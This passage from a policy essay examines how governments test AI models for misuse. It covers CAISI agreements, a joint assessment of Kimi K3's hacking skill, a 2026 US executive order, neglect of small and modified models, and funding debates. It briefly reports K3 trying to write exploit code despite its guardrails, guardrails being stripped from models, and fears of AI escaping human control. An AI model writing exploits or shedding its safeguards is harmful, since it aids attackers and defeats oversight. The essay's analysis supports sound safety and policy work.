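CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. According to Hadley's article *Guardrails Under Test*, these agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A test for chemical weapons would detect some of the help a model could give terrorists, but not help with planning a knife attack.

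The British and American institutes examine open-weight models that are powerful enough. In July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the institutes released a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. Its guardrails didn't stop it from trying to write programs that exploit security flaws. The assessment was useful, but K3 has more than 90 times as many parameters as the largest model that would normally count as small.

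### The June 2026 order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 also focuses on hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified tests and voluntary scheme described earlier. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

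Because the designation depends on ability rather than compute, it could apply to a small model that was exceptionally good at hacking. But the government would probably learn of such a model only if its developer voluntarily disclosed it. A start-up might do that to win government customers, but the seller of a criminal chatbot has no reason to.

Another part of the order, which applies to models of any size, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit another crime during a break-in. It names laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). The priority would cover a thief who used a stripped model to write malware and steal a company's payroll data, but not someone who made a sexual fake from a classmate's public photograph, because that involves no break-in.

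### Why small models get less attention

One possible reason is that a single small model usually does less harm than a frontier model might. Biological design models offer a rough way to check this. They are mostly small, but they have received attention from RAND, the international safety report and some frontier companies. So officials and researchers seem to care more about the worst thing a model could do than about its size.

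That makes sense for choosing which individual models to test, but it can hide the total harm from many models. An adapter made to generate images of one woman may harm only her. Civitai had tens of thousands of celebrity models, none of which would have looked like a national emergency on its own.

Governments may also find it easier to deal with frontier models because they know which companies make them. The Seoul commitments, CAISI's agreements and the June order all depend on a company's cooperation. A safety commitment signed by an anonymous uploader would be of little use, and the maker of a nudification app may not want anyone to know who owns it.

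The EU's nudification ban fits this explanation, because it became urgent only when people used a large company's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos. The number of images would have alarmed politicians anyway, so the company's prominence can't explain all of the urgency. Small models do have companies in their supply chain, such as Hugging Face, which officials could press to check uploads even if they never found the uploaders.

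A third explanation is that much of the harm is already illegal. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material as examples in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, so legislators don't need a separate AI law for every existing crime.

Existing law doesn't always cover harmful AI tools. Britain had to create a new offence because its laws on child abuse images didn't apply to the models that generate them. Police also need the skills and staff to enforce the law. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* summarises a study with the Alan Turing Institute, which found that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime, child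 abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The fact that something is already illegal is a good reason not to write redundant laws, but it doesn't justify doing nothing else.

Finally, responsibility is split. In Britain, the science department runs the AI Security Institute, the Home Office handles criminal law, Ofcom regulates online platforms and the police investigate offenders. A charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, finds many of the abuse images. A model repository could easily be a minor concern for all of them, though this is hard to prove, and the institute's work with the Home Office shows that agencies can cooperate. Split responsibility also makes official effort look smaller than it is, since the institute's budget doesn't include the detectives who investigate these images.

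### The argument about funding

Hadley puts more of the blame on AI safety's funders, arguing in CTC Sentinel that philanthropic money comes mainly from a small group interested in catastrophic and existential risks, such as an AI system escaping human control. Hadley considers work on these risks legitimate but thinks it takes money and attention away from work on fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation, which are already happening. Hadley proposes a network that would give specialists in each harm the tools and training to test models using common standards and publish the results. Hadley sees little use for another international body on existential risk.

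GNET makes a similar complaint about AI companies, saying they concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and rogue AI and pay too little attention to terrorism. It cites findings from Tech Against Terrorism and the University of Cambridge that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for uses including propaganda and attack planning. Because Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, GNET's complaint isn't fully independent support for Hadley's.

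Hadley's case would be stronger with numbers. Hadley writes that "billions of dollars" support research on existential scenarios but doesn't itemise the money. Hadley also calls those scenarios very improbable "on any honest reckoning", which many AI researchers would dispute, and gives neither an estimate nor an argument for one.

The probability matters a great deal. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year:

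10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000

If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year, the expected toll is one death a year. Somebody who believes the chance is much higher could reasonably spend far more on prevention than somebody who accepts that figure, even if the catastrophe never happens. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to settle the argument, and the fact that other harms are already happening doesn't settle it either.

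Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should concentrate on the frontier and apply to large AI developers, which lawmakers could identify by, for example, annual spending on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten companies produce frontier systems in the United States. Their proposal doesn't cover narrow systems, such as those for processing insurance claims or recognising faces, though they accept that harmful uses of AI may need new laws.

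One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasons is that governments have few people with the right technical skills. As more models pass a fixed compute threshold, regulators have to spread those people over more companies and may miss the most serious dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want regulation to help governments learn about new risks before they cause harm. This is a convincing argument for keeping frontier rules away from thousands of small developers, and the earlier calculation of how long reviewing every upload would take supports it.

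It is less convincing as a reason to neglect small models altogether, because work on them often needs different people, and so competes with frontier model testing more for money than for experts. A virologist who tests frontier models, for example, wouldn't be much help in tracing the owner of a nudification app.

The two kinds of work also overlap. Hadley estimates that a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether someone can remove the guardrails from a newly released frontier model. That test would be worth funding even for someone who cares only about catastrophes, since a catastrophe might begin with a frontier model that has no guardrails. For a funder, the useful comparison is between the next grant for each kind of work, and we may learn more from a first test of a neglected problem than from a tenth test of a familiar one.

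### How to measure neglect

The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million for 2025–26. DSIT, the science department, has published plans to give it £60 million each year after that until 2029–30, a cut of 9 percent before inflation. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

CAISI is much smaller. Members of Congress put its latest annual allocation at $10 million in a letter asking for more (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). NIST's figure is $11 million, which it planned to raise to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year (NIST, *Budget Updates and Discussion*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). But NIST says the increase is meant to speed up innovation and strengthen America's position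 in the AI market, so the extra money wouldn't necessarily pay for tests of harmful small models.

None of these totals shows how much either body spends on small or altered models. A spending figure for the British institute's criminal misuse team would be more useful, especially if it separated work on companies' own products from work on models that others have modified. CAISI could publish the same breakdown.

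Even a detailed budget wouldn't show whether a government is spending enough. Whether, say, £5 million a year is sufficient depends on how common these harms are, and Bengio and colleagues found that nobody has good data on that. Regular surveys of victims would help, provided they asked the same questions each year.

Published tests would show more directly what officials pay attention to. A useful count of them would record how many of the tested models were small, how many had been altered by third parties, and whether the tests covered fraud and sexual abuse as well as weapons and hacking. The count would have to allow for secret work, because the British institute can't safely publish everything it learns about how offenders make abuse images. A short list of publications might therefore reflect caution rather than neglect.

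The EU's nudification ban and Britain's offence on child abuse image generators are too recent for prosecutions to show whether they work. Police also need to record whether an offender used AI and, if possible, which model, or these cases will be counted only in the general figures for fraud and indecent images. The Lancaster study recommends an AI crime taskforce within Britain's National Crime Agency, which could collect those records as well as investigate the crimes.
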